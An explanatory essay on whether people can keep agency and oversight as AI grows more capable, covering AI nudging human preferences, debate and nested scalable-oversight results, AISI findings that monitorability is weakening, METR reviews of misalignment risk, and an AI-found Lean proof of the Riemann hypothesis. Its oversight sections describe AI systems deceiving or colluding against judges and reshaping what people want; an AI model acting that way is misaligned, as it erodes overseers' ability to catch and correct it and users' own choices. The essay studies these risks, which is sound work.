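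Yudkowsky isn't against greater intelligence as such, and he would like people to grow into Minds themselves over time. But as one reader points out, somebody will want to do that faster than the rest, who will then be living beside a Mind anyway. Yudkowsky also imagines an opponent objecting that people couldn't keep the Culture's wealth without the Minds, and he answers that the Minds would then be a necessary evil. That concedes a good deal to the guardian's defenders, since many people would accept such an evil for another 300 years of healthy life.

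Nick Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* (2024) extends the worry about achievement to leisure. According to the summary in *David Udell's Shortform*, machines would be better than people even there. Anyone who wanted to learn something could ask a machine to put the knowledge painlessly into their head, so studying for the sake of learning would be mere masochism. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, now has a council on such questions. The council's founding document, *Offloading Ourselves* (The New Atlantis, 2026), describes job loss, bias and safety as vital concerns but human meaning and purpose as deeper ones.

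People seem able to enjoy things that machines do better. They still play chess, and hikers walk up mountains that have a cable car. Some actions lose their point if anyone else does them. A grieving friend may want a letter from you, even if a machine might write a better one.

An AI guardian that understood this would let people struggle with their own problems when they wanted to, but it would have to decide how badly to let them fail. If it always stepped in before a mountain rescue team lost a climber, no life would depend on the rescuers, but if it didn't, climbers would die so that the rescuers could feel useful. The objection doesn't depend on the AI making mistakes, because even a perfect AI would face this choice. It is a decent reason not to let an AI choose one's career, but a poor reason to refuse cancer treatment from one.

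### When AI changes what people want

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an AI could do exactly what people intend and still reduce their agency by changing what they intend. If an AI's goal is to make recommendations that people approve of, its task is easier when their wishes are simple and predictable. This gives it a reason to make them so, even if it never lies or seeks power. People might not notice, because they tend to feel in control when an action has the result they expected, even if something else has shaped their goals. They could then end up with judgements that aren't authentically their own. Sharma and colleagues looked for this danger in conversations with Claude.

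The incentive is weaker than it sounds, because an AI has a reason to simplify people's future wishes only if its training or planning takes future approval into account. A system that optimizes only for approval of today's answer has no incentive to make people easier to please tomorrow, though it might still change them by accident.

Mitelut and colleagues define agency as the range of worthwhile goals that a person will be able to pursue. They write it as a sum

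F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

where f(g) is the value of a goal g, taking into account both how much it would contribute to the person's well-being and whether they could achieve it. The AI should then choose the action with the highest total of expected human approval and future agency. Since a large gain in one goal could make up for the complete loss of another, they multiply the value of any goal that the action has made worse by a penalty weight.

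The penalty is meant to count against advice that rules out a goal, but it doesn't. Suppose a student could become a doctor or a musician, and each goal is worth 10. One piece of advice would raise medicine to 25 and reduce music to zero, for a total of 25. Another would raise both to 11, for a total of 22. The penalty multiplies the value of music by a weight, so when music is worth zero, the penalty is zero too. Subtracting the 10 points that the student loses would work better, because the first piece of advice would then score 15, less than the second's 22.

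People often use their agency to close off options. Someone who commits to medicine or joins a monastery gives up other possible lives on purpose. An AI that tried to keep every option open would interfere with these choices.

The paper also simulates a person repeatedly choosing among four options that are equally good on average. In the first simulation, the options give 1, 4, 10 or 100 points, with chances of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1% respectively, so each averages one point per try. The person chooses at random while an AI watches and learns. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the AI ranked the four options highest 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. It had developed preferences that the person didn't share, though it had no way to act on them.

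Next, the researchers let each option's value to the person drift at random, and all four options generally stayed in use. They then added an AI that recommended the option it expected the person to value most, and each recommendation slightly raised that option's value. Each nudge was 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person increasingly chose a single option and the others fell out of use. The person also collected more reward than without the AI, so the AI had served them well by their own altered standards.

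Such a small nudge can matter because it always pushes the same way, while random pushes mostly cancel out. If each random push moves a value one unit up or down, 10,000 of them typically leave it about 100 units from where it started. The same number of nudges of 1/200 of a unit, all in one direction, add up to 50 units. An AI that knew only the person's original values narrowed the choices less, and a hard limit on how far the AI could shift any value narrowed them even less.

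These toy simulations show that, under their stated assumptions, an AI can narrow a person's choices without deceiving them, having hostile goals or misunderstanding what they want. They don't show that this is likely, because the researchers programmed the nudge, and the AI didn't learn on its own that changing people's wishes helps it succeed. The simulated person also never gets bored and hears from only one adviser. To learn whether real AI has this effect, researchers would need to compare what people choose with and without it over months or years.

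Researchers have proposed several ways to build human agency into an AI's goals. Mitelut and colleagues conclude that developers should make agency a separate objective and penalize its loss so heavily that no economic gain would outweigh it. Nobody could calculate how every action affects everyone's future, so they suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a checklist. They also expect that AI systems will increasingly have to judge how actions affect agency, because people won't be able to. If so, people would depend on AI to protect their agency.

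Mitelut and colleagues argue that preserving human agency must be an explicit goal for AI. They expect some to reply that an AI that truly followed people's intentions wouldn't need this goal, since someone who asks it to cure cancer surely doesn't intend it to take away people's control over their lives. Their answer is that people may not notice they are losing agency, and so can't be relied on to object.

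Whether the problem would remain with a perfect AI depends on what "perfect" means. An AI that perfectly satisfied whatever people wanted at the time could still reshape their wishes, and making it more reliable wouldn't help. An AI that also respected how people would like their wishes to change would avoid the problem, but it would have to tell good influences from bad ones, which is difficult because nobody's wishes start out free of influence. Gratitude may not be a reliable test, because students are often grateful to a good teacher who changed what they want, and the simulated person with one option left would presumably be grateful too.

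## Can people supervise a system more capable than they are?

The power to overrule an AI is of little use to people who can't tell when to use it. By the fifth step of the argument, nobody can check the AI's work any more. This doesn't follow from the intellectual gap alone, because people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. A diner who can't cook can tell that the soup is too salty, and a homeowner who couldn't have mended the roof can see that it no longer leaks.

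### Checking an answer and finding one

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 might take someone half an hour with pencil and paper, but confirming that 83 and 97 work takes a minute. The check is the same whether the answer came from a child who guessed or a machine far cleverer than anyone alive. Many practical problems are also easier to check than to solve. A school may need weeks to draw up a timetable for 900 pupils, but a clerk can soon confirm that nobody has to be in two rooms at once.

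A small change to the question can remove this advantage. Suppose a delivery company asks an AI for a route through 40 towns that is under 2,000 kilometres long. The dispatcher can check the answer by adding up the distances. If the company asks for the shortest route instead, adding up the distances doesn't show whether a shorter one exists. Similarly, a doctor can confirm that a treatment plan contains nothing the patient is allergic to without knowing whether another plan would have worked better.

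Supervisors can often manage by ruling out bad answers, even if they can't tell which answer is best. A bank, for example, can avoid ruinous loans much more easily than it can prove that its loans are the best possible. But whoever chooses among the acceptable answers still has real authority over which one people get.

### When checking is no easier

Some answers take too long to test. If an AI designs a flood barrier to withstand the worst storm in a century, the town can measure the barrier's height on the day it opens, but may wait decades for a storm strong enough to test whether it holds.

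Rare mistakes are hard to find by spot-checking. If a lending model makes a serious error in one application out of 100, an officer who rechecks 300 random files has a 95% chance of coming across at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, she needs to recheck about 30,000 files for the same chance. She also has to recognise the error, which she may no longer be able to do if her judgement has faded.

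Vague goals cause a different problem. A council might ask an AI to make the town centre livelier. The council can count visitors, but residents may never agree on whether the place has become lively or just crowded. A cleverer inspector wouldn't help much, because the council hasn't settled what the inspector should look for.

An AI can also produce more than anyone can read. Suppose an agent writes 50,000 lines of code overnight and a careful reviewer gets through 400 lines an hour. The review would take 125 hours, or more than three working weeks. Sixteen reviewers could finish in a day, but none of them would have read the whole program, so they could miss a fault in how two parts fit together. Omissions are even harder to spot. If a 600-page evacuation plan for a town leaves out the hospital, only someone who knows the town would notice.

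The largest decisions tend to have all of these problems. A pension reform takes forty years to show its full effects, people disagree about what would be fair, and the draft law may run to thousands of pages. For decisions like this, people have much less reason to expect that checking an answer will be easier than finding one.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

Scalable oversight means methods for supervising a system more capable than its overseer. Some change how the system learns from its overseer, and others use additional AI systems to make checking easier.

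In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a strong model could learn well from a weaker one. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a small model that was about as capable as GPT-2 from 2019 and made many mistakes. On language tasks, GPT-4 did better than the small model. With the best training method, it typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The researchers called this weak-to-strong generalisation. GPT-4 could probably do these tasks well already, so the small model's answers mainly had to indicate which task to do.

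This is encouraging if people are going to be the weak teachers, since a powerful model might work out what they mean from flawed examples. But GPT-4 still performed worse than it could have if trained on correct answers. It also gained much less at predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, a task closer to the vague goals that people most need help with. The researchers could tell how well the method had worked only because they had the correct answers, which people supervising an AI on questions beyond them wouldn't have.

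### How a debate could help a weaker judge

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge who couldn't find the truth alone could recognise it once a capable opponent had attacked the falsehood.

For example, suppose a chain of bakeries made a million sales last year, and two AI systems disagree about the total. The loan officer can't add up a million receipts, so she asks each system for the total of the first half of the sales and the total of the second half. Since their overall totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, and she has them split that half again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single sale, and she looks up the receipt. The honest system has given correct totals throughout,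 so the receipt matches its figure and shows that the other system's is wrong.

Irving and colleagues proved a much more general result, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) recounts. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in certain board games played on very large boards. Seeing the first player win one game wouldn't settle it, because the loser may have missed a better move, which an opponent in a debate has every reason to find.

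The first version of the proof assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. Later work showed that, for some questions, the result also holds for debaters with realistic limits.

The bakery dispute depends on conditions that real disputes often lack. A receipt settles the officer's last question, but an argument about whether a town needs another bank branch might never reach a question that evidence can settle so clearly. The honest system also has to locate the error, and someone can know that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Finally, the two systems have to disagree. If they had similar training and made the same mistake, or worked together to deceive the judge, she would have no disagreement to examine.

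### What happened when researchers tried it

Early experiments gave the debaters more information than the judge. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) asked questions about stories that only the debaters had read. Human judges were right 60% of the time by themselves and 88% of the time after a debate in which the debaters could quote from the story. This is a large gain, but the judges lacked information rather than ability, since they could have answered most of the questions themselves if they had read the story.

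Results are much less consistent when the judge is simply weaker. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues had weak AI models judge stronger ones. According to *The Oversight Game*, they found that oversight worked in some conditions but failed when the gap in capability grew too large.

Two years later, researchers have a better idea of what those conditions are. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), one AI proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, a second criticised it, and a weaker third acted as judge. The judge made better decisions with the critic than with the proposer alone, provided that the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check.

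In two pairings of models, the critic was no better than the judge, and the debate had no effect. Once a critic joined in, the judges' rate of checking also fell by tens of percentage points, and they treated the criticism as testimony. People might well do the same, especially when tired, since many accept a single AI's answer without checking it.

A single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added no measurable improvement, so the method takes much less work to use. But a computer could confirm the right answers to the tasks, so the result may not carry over to vaguer questions.

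People may be better judges of a debate than weak AI models are. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares what judges believed before and after a debate. Accuracy after the debate doesn't show whether a judge learned anything, since a judge who is right 85% of the time may have been just as accurate beforehand. The human judges corrected themselves, and those who were less confident gained more. Results for AI judges were mixed. In one setting, debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about 85% to 90% and lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance.

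This would be good news for a person who judges a debate directly, but less good for plans that rely on AI judges, which would have to do most of the judging if there were millions of decisions to check.

Weak judges may do better when the two AI systems cooperate instead of debating. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a procedure in which the systems work through their disagreement step by step until they agree on an answer. For one pair of systems, this beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judges, but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse than debate with two stronger ones. The weakest judges presumably found it easier to follow an agreed line of reasoning than to judge a sophisticated debate.

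If the gap keeps growing, people will increasingly be the weakest judges, so this result is relevant to them. But if both systems make the same mistake, agreement protects less than argument does, and a judge who needs the systems to agree before following the reasoning would have trouble noticing the mistake.

### How success depends on the size of the gap

All these experiments used particular models, and the next generation will be different. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to work out how oversight changes as both the overseer and the system it supervises improve. They treated oversight as a contest in which the supervised system tries to get past the overseer, and used the Elo formula from chess to give every model a separate rating in each role. They measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote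 on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

In their model, skill at a task depends on general ability in three stages. If g is general ability and E is the Elo rating for the task, then

E = E₁ when g is below g₁

E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

E = E₂ when g is above g₂

Below g₁, the player is too weak to play properly, so a little more ability makes no difference. A toddler who becomes slightly cleverer still loses every game of chess. Between g₁ and g₂, skill rises with slope α, meaning each point of general ability adds α points of skill. Above g₂, the player is already as good as anyone can be.

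The researchers tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. A player who starts with 1 and then brings the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21 can't lose. Language models wrote programs to play the game, and their results roughly followed the three stages. Once a model was capable enough to find the winning method, more capability didn't help.

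The last stage matters for people because anyone who has learned the method plays this game as well as a superintelligence could. If an important oversight task also had a performance ceiling that people could reach, they could keep up with AI on that task no matter how far behind they fell on others. It is unclear how many important tasks have such a ceiling.

Engels and colleagues then had AI models play four oversight games. One was a debate. The others were a party game about finding a hidden traitor, a code-review task and a simulated crisis. For a supervised system 400 points ahead in general ability, they estimated these rates of success:

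| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Party game | 13.5% |
| Code review | 10.0% |
| Simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is barely better than chance, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. The rates in the other games are much lower, but a player who acted at random in those games would almost never win. Oversight that succeeds 10% of the time does harm only if somebody relies on it.

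The trends were more encouraging than these figures. In three of the four games, extra general ability helped the overseer more than the supervised system, while in code review it helped the supervised system more. In debate, more capable judges were right more often, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On one of the four sets of debate questions, extra ability made little difference to either side. The AI persuaders in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues had no opponent, and an equally capable one may cancel out much of their advantage.

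### Chains of supervisors

If an AI is too capable for people to supervise directly, they could try to work up to it in stages. They would use a trusted AI to supervise a somewhat stronger one. If that worked, they would trust the stronger one and use it to supervise the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight, and they model the conditions under which it would help.

Suppose the final system is 400 points ahead of the first overseer in general ability, and every point of general ability adds one point of skill at the oversight task on both sides. Let D be the final system's lead over the first overseer on that task, and let n be the number of steps. At each step, the supervised system leads its overseer on the task by

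D − 400 + 400/n

The first part, D − 400, is the lead the supervised side would have if the two were equal in general ability. The second part, 400/n, is the extra lead from being one step more capable. The Elo formula turns the total into a chance of success, p. Every step has to succeed, so the chance for the whole chain is pⁿ.

In the first pair of columns below, the final system leads the first overseer by 400 points on the oversight task as well (D = 400). In the second pair, the two are equal on that task (D = 0), although the final system is more capable in general.

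| Steps | Lead at each step, D = 400 | Chain succeeds | Lead at each step, D = 0 | Chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 0 | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | −200 | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 3.2% | −267 | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | −300 | 52.0% |

When D = 400, adding a second step cuts the supervised system's lead at each step from 400 points to 200 and raises the overseer's chance of winning each step from 9.1% to 24.0%. But the overseer must now win both steps, and the chance of that is only 5.8% (24.0% of 24.0%). Splitting the gap further lowers the overall chance again. In this example the two sides would be evenly matched at equal general ability, so the overseer has a slightly less than even chance at even the smallest step.

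When D = 0, an overseer with the same general capability as the system it supervises would be 400 points ahead of it on the task. With two steps, each overseer has a 76.0% chance of succeeding, and the whole chain succeeds 57.7% of the time. Adding a third and fourth step raises each overseer's chance further, but not enough to offset the extra chances to fail.

Extra steps therefore help only when the task gives the overseer a large enough advantage. With a general gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the overseer would lead by more than about 174 points if both sides had equal general ability.

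A chain of supervisors can help a great deal when the task gives overseers a large advantage. If the two ends of the chain were 1,200 points apart in general capability but level on the oversight task, supervision in one step would succeed half the time, and a chain of six steps would succeed about 98% of the time. But overseers would need a 1,200-point lead on that task over equally capable opponents. Tasks where checking an answer is far easier than finding one might come close, but a chain would do very little for the pension reform.

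### How far to trust the model

No people acted as overseers in these games, so nobody knows where a loan officer would fall on the curves. Chatbot Arena ratings also partly reflect which answers people like rather than general ability. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, and their formula treats each step as independent. But a flaw that one supervisor only partly corrects could make the next less reliable, or a later supervisor might catch what an earlier one missed.

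An overseer can also win a game without making the stronger system trustworthy. It might catch one attempt at deception but not know how to train the system to stop deceiving. The chain relies on the stronger system being safe to use as the next overseer once the current one has succeeded.

The model may be too pessimistic in another respect. The researchers had instructed all the supervised systems to try to win. The gradual loss of control in the five-step argument can happen with aligned AI, which makes honest mistakes and has no reason to hide them. Such mistakes are probably easier to find, though the four games can't show how much easier.

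Overseers also have to succeed more than once. Engels and colleagues consider a case in which any failure would mean permanent loss of control. If each round of oversight has a chance f of failing, the chance of getting through k rounds is (1 − f)ᵏ. With one round a month and a 1% chance of failure, the chance of still being in control falls to one half after 69 months. With the 57.7% success rate from the table, it falls to one third after two rounds.

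Most failures aren't permanent, since developers can often notice a fault and repair it. But the calculation gives a sense of how reliable oversight would have to be if some failures were permanent. For comparison, American rules for nuclear reactors aim to keep the chance of core damage below one in 10,000 a year.

Even a chain that worked perfectly would leave people dependent on it. The loan officer might understand the first AI reasonably well, but she would have to rely on its assessment of the second, and on the second's assessment of the third. Such trust can be reasonable, as Hardwig argued about human experts, but she still could not check any of the last AI's work herself.

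### Overseeing today's models

A simple form of this arrangement is already normal. One leading AI agent typically monitors another while it works, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI is a government body that tests leading models before their release.

In May 2026, AISI warned, based on 25 interviews with experts, that the foundations of oversight were likely to erode unless someone intervened (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). The institute then tracked the properties that make it possible to catch new models doing something undesirable. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

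The finding is about how easily overseers could catch misbehaviour, not how often models misbehave. The decline need not continue, because developers could give more weight to keeping their models easy to oversee. But the finding is a bad sign for anyone who hoped that oversight would improve by itself as AI improved.

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report arguing that its models posed little risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, which may not last. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the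 company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

A model's limited ability is a good reason to think it safe today. A bank, for example, needn't worry much about harm its model isn't capable of causing. But this reason gets weaker as models become more capable, whereas good oversight would stay useful for longer.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the risks of AI taking over research and development. For this one, Anthropic supplied a private version of its report and extensive unpublished data. The reviewers again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

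## Can people understand what only AI can discover?

A computer can confirm every step of a mathematical proof, so mathematicians can know that an AI's proof is right without matching the AI's ability. As a result, in November 2026 they knew that one of the most famous statements in their subject was true, but hardly anyone could explain why.

### Knowing that something is true and knowing why

The first four odd numbers, 1, 3, 5 and 7, add up to 16, which is 4 × 4. The first five add up to 25, which is 5 × 5. A computer could confirm this pattern in a billion cases without showing anyone why it holds.

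Someone with a bag of pebbles can see why consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always add up to a square number. One pebble is a 1 × 1 square. Three more, laid along two of its sides, make it 2 × 2, and another five make it 3 × 3. The same person can use this idea to answer a new question, such as what the odd numbers from 7 to 15 add up to. The answer must be 55, because these numbers turn a 3 × 3 square of 9 pebbles into an 8 × 8 square of 64.

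Understanding is partly an ability, so other people can test for it by asking someone to apply an idea to a new case, or to say what would go wrong if one assumption changed. This view of understanding also explains why mathematicians look for new proofs of theorems that nobody doubts.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann stated in 1859, concerns the zeta function. For any number s above 1, this is the sum

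ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Multiplying one factor for each prime number gives the same value, so the function carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which form a plane. The hypothesis says that all the zeros of the function lie on a single line in that plane, apart from some that are easy to find. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this gives the best possible limit on how far the count of primes can be from its expected value. A standard formula predicts 78,628 primes below one million, and there are 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula is never off by more than about 550 at that size, and a similar limit holds for numbers far too large for anyone to count the primes below them.

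On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions, which he had found with Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that the proof consisted of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. There was no accompanying paper. Alpöge had guided the approach, but he admitted that he couldn't keep up with Claude near the end and hadn't mastered much of the mathematics it used.

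He also joked that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but the real figure is about 60,000, Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. At 20 pages a day, reading it would take more than eight years.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean relies on a small program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows logically from the axioms or from earlier steps. The kernel takes no account of who wrote the proof. A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean. Volunteers had confirmed four things:

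1. The statement in Lean really is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid.

Computers can do nearly all the work on the last three. The first needs people, because no program can check whether a formal statement matches what they meant. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. An obvious way to write this in Lean makes it false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

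That slip does little harm, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that made the statement too easy to prove would be worse. If someone accidentally defined the zeta function so that it had no zeros, "all its zeros lie on the line" would be trivially true, and proving it would not prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In this case, people wrote the statement before there was a proof to check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how the statement was added to Mathlib, where experts vetted it. To know what Claude proved, a mathematician therefore has to read only a short statement and the definitions it depends on, not the 17 million lines.

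Other statements are much harder to read. The company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote, and Buzzard had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups. If such cases become common, people may understand neither the questions nor the answers. People also have to check what a proof covers. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 of its results in October. In about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did.

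The kernel could also have a flaw. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents became good at finding bugs in it in 2026. Lean now comes with four additional kernels. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent, under the close supervision of the programmer Joachim Breitner. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that a bug in one kernel will hopefully be missing from another. Some people feared that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner has never seen an agent try this without being told to.

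Checkers that people had written in other programming languages also accepted the AI's proof, so the verification doesn't rely only on a program written by an AI. The result is about as certain as anything in mathematics, and people can believe it without trusting Claude.

Five days after the original release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. The team also made a "readable" edition about four times as long. A shorter proof is easier to store and check, but people may need the extra length to follow it.

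Even a written proof may not explain what the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. Anyone who studied the written version would learn a different argument from the one Lean confirmed.

### What people can do with a proof they don't understand

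Mathematicians had already proved many results by assuming that the Riemann hypothesis or its generalisation was true, and those results now hold without that assumption. For example, in 1976 Gary Miller devised a fast test for prime numbers that was guaranteed to be correct only if the generalised hypothesis was true. Programmers can now rely on the test without reading Claude's proof.

But people can't learn from the certificate which ideas in the proof matter, where else they might work or what to ask next. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the Riemann proof as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results. People can read the most digested, a proof about an idealised fluid without friction. They can follow the general strategy of the second, about ordinary fluids, though it still needs a proper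 write-up.

AI could presumably extend the proof by itself, so research could continue. Mathematicians would be better off than the loan officer, because the checker would stop them from approving anything false. But if they didn't know what the last answer meant, they would have trouble choosing the next problem sensibly, and real authority over the direction of research could pass to the AI.

### The Fields medallists' complaint

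Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, had warned about this in September in a declaration titled *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accept that AI can solve major problems, but object that AI companies treat solutions as the goal, when a solution is only a "tool and proxy" for understanding.

For generations, anyone who solved a famous problem had almost certainly found new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until students could learn them from a textbook. Supervisors also set problems mainly so that students would develop by working on them. The medallists fear that a flood of rushed AI solutions could stop mathematicians from passing on ideas in these ways. This is the third step of the argument, applied to a whole profession. More than 7,000 people signed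 the statement within five days.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics is in crisis but doesn't accept that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others, including him, lean towards understanding things in order to solve problems. He thinks having both has been good for the subject.

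Gowers does agree that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He took the differences between successive cubes (1, 8, 27, 64, 125), then the differences between those, and so on:

7, 19, 37, 61
12, 18, 24
6, 6

Young Gowers noticed that nth powers always end in a constant row of this kind, and he later understood the topic far better because he had found this himself. Euler had settled the case of cubes over 200 years earlier, so people can still learn from working on a problem that has already been solved. But Gowers didn't know about Euler's result, and a child today could get the answer from a chatbot before trying the problem.

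Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is less worried. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have always used theorems they don't fully understand. Finding longitude was once a great scientific problem, and nobody regrets that GPS now solves it for them. He seems right about most users of a theorem. But some engineers understand GPS well enough to repair it, whereas nobody understood the Riemann proof that well when it came out.

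In the second response, M. Levent Doğan shares the medallists' view of understanding but blames universities and journals, which have rewarded people for producing papers all along. Mathematicians could fix that without help from AI companies. In *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026), the maths educator Grant Sanderson suggests doing this by giving new and compelling explanations the sort of academic credit that new proofs have had.

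### Explaining the proof

Some mathematicians began explaining the proof without waiting for credit. Michael Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the proof appeared and a 265-page version a day later. He wrote it with help from three AI systems, and it covers only the original hypothesis. The guide reduces the proof to thirteen statements in the language of classical number theory. It proves none of them outright, so readers must still rely on Lean for those.

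On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a lecture theatre in Cambridge to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive site for non-mathematicians that an AI model wrote at a biologist's request. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas. The results of two weeks of effort are therefore weak evidence about whether people will succeed.

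AI may turn out to be good at teaching people what it discovers. In October, Tao invited mathematicians to try using AI to improve human understanding rather than replace it (*An experimental AI-math challenge*, 2026). But a fluent explanation could make readers feel that they understand when they don't, much as Shaw and Nave's participants were too confident about their puzzles. A fair test of understanding would be to give readers a new problem to solve without the AI.

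### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Researchers have run a similar test in chess. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that people didn't have.

They started with positions in which AlphaZero chose one line of play over another. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these numbers for patterns that were stronger along the chosen line than along the rejected one, and treated each such pattern as a possible concept.

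They then filtered the concepts twice. First, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each concept and kept the concept only if the training helped that version find the right moves in new positions. Second, they dropped any concept that patterns from human games explained as well as patterns from AlphaZero's own games did.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions, which were moves with no explanation in words, and tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

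This is encouraging, but the experiment was tiny, with four people solving a few dozen positions. There was no comparison group, so practice or easier positions may account for part of the improvement. The filter also removed whatever a weaker program couldn't learn. The experiment therefore shows that people can probably learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but not how much.

### Go after AlphaGo

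Go players have had longer to learn from AI. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, in March 2016, and within about two years anyone could download a strong Go program.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a strong program to rate 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made over 71 years. The players' decisions improved markedly after AI surpassed humans at the game. They also made more moves that hadn't appeared in earlier games, and these new moves were better than the new moves players made before AI surpassed them.

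That doesn't necessarily mean that AI had freed players to think for themselves, because a move can be new to the human record and still come from a program that the player studied at home. In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues (2025) analysed about 750,000 professional moves and found results that fit copying fairly well. Players matched the AI's moves more often, and they improved most early in the game, the part that is easiest to memorise.

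Players must be doing more than copying, because opponents soon leave any memorised line and the player then has to know what the earlier moves were for. Neither study can cleanly separate copying from understanding. A better test would compare players in positions that no program had shown them.

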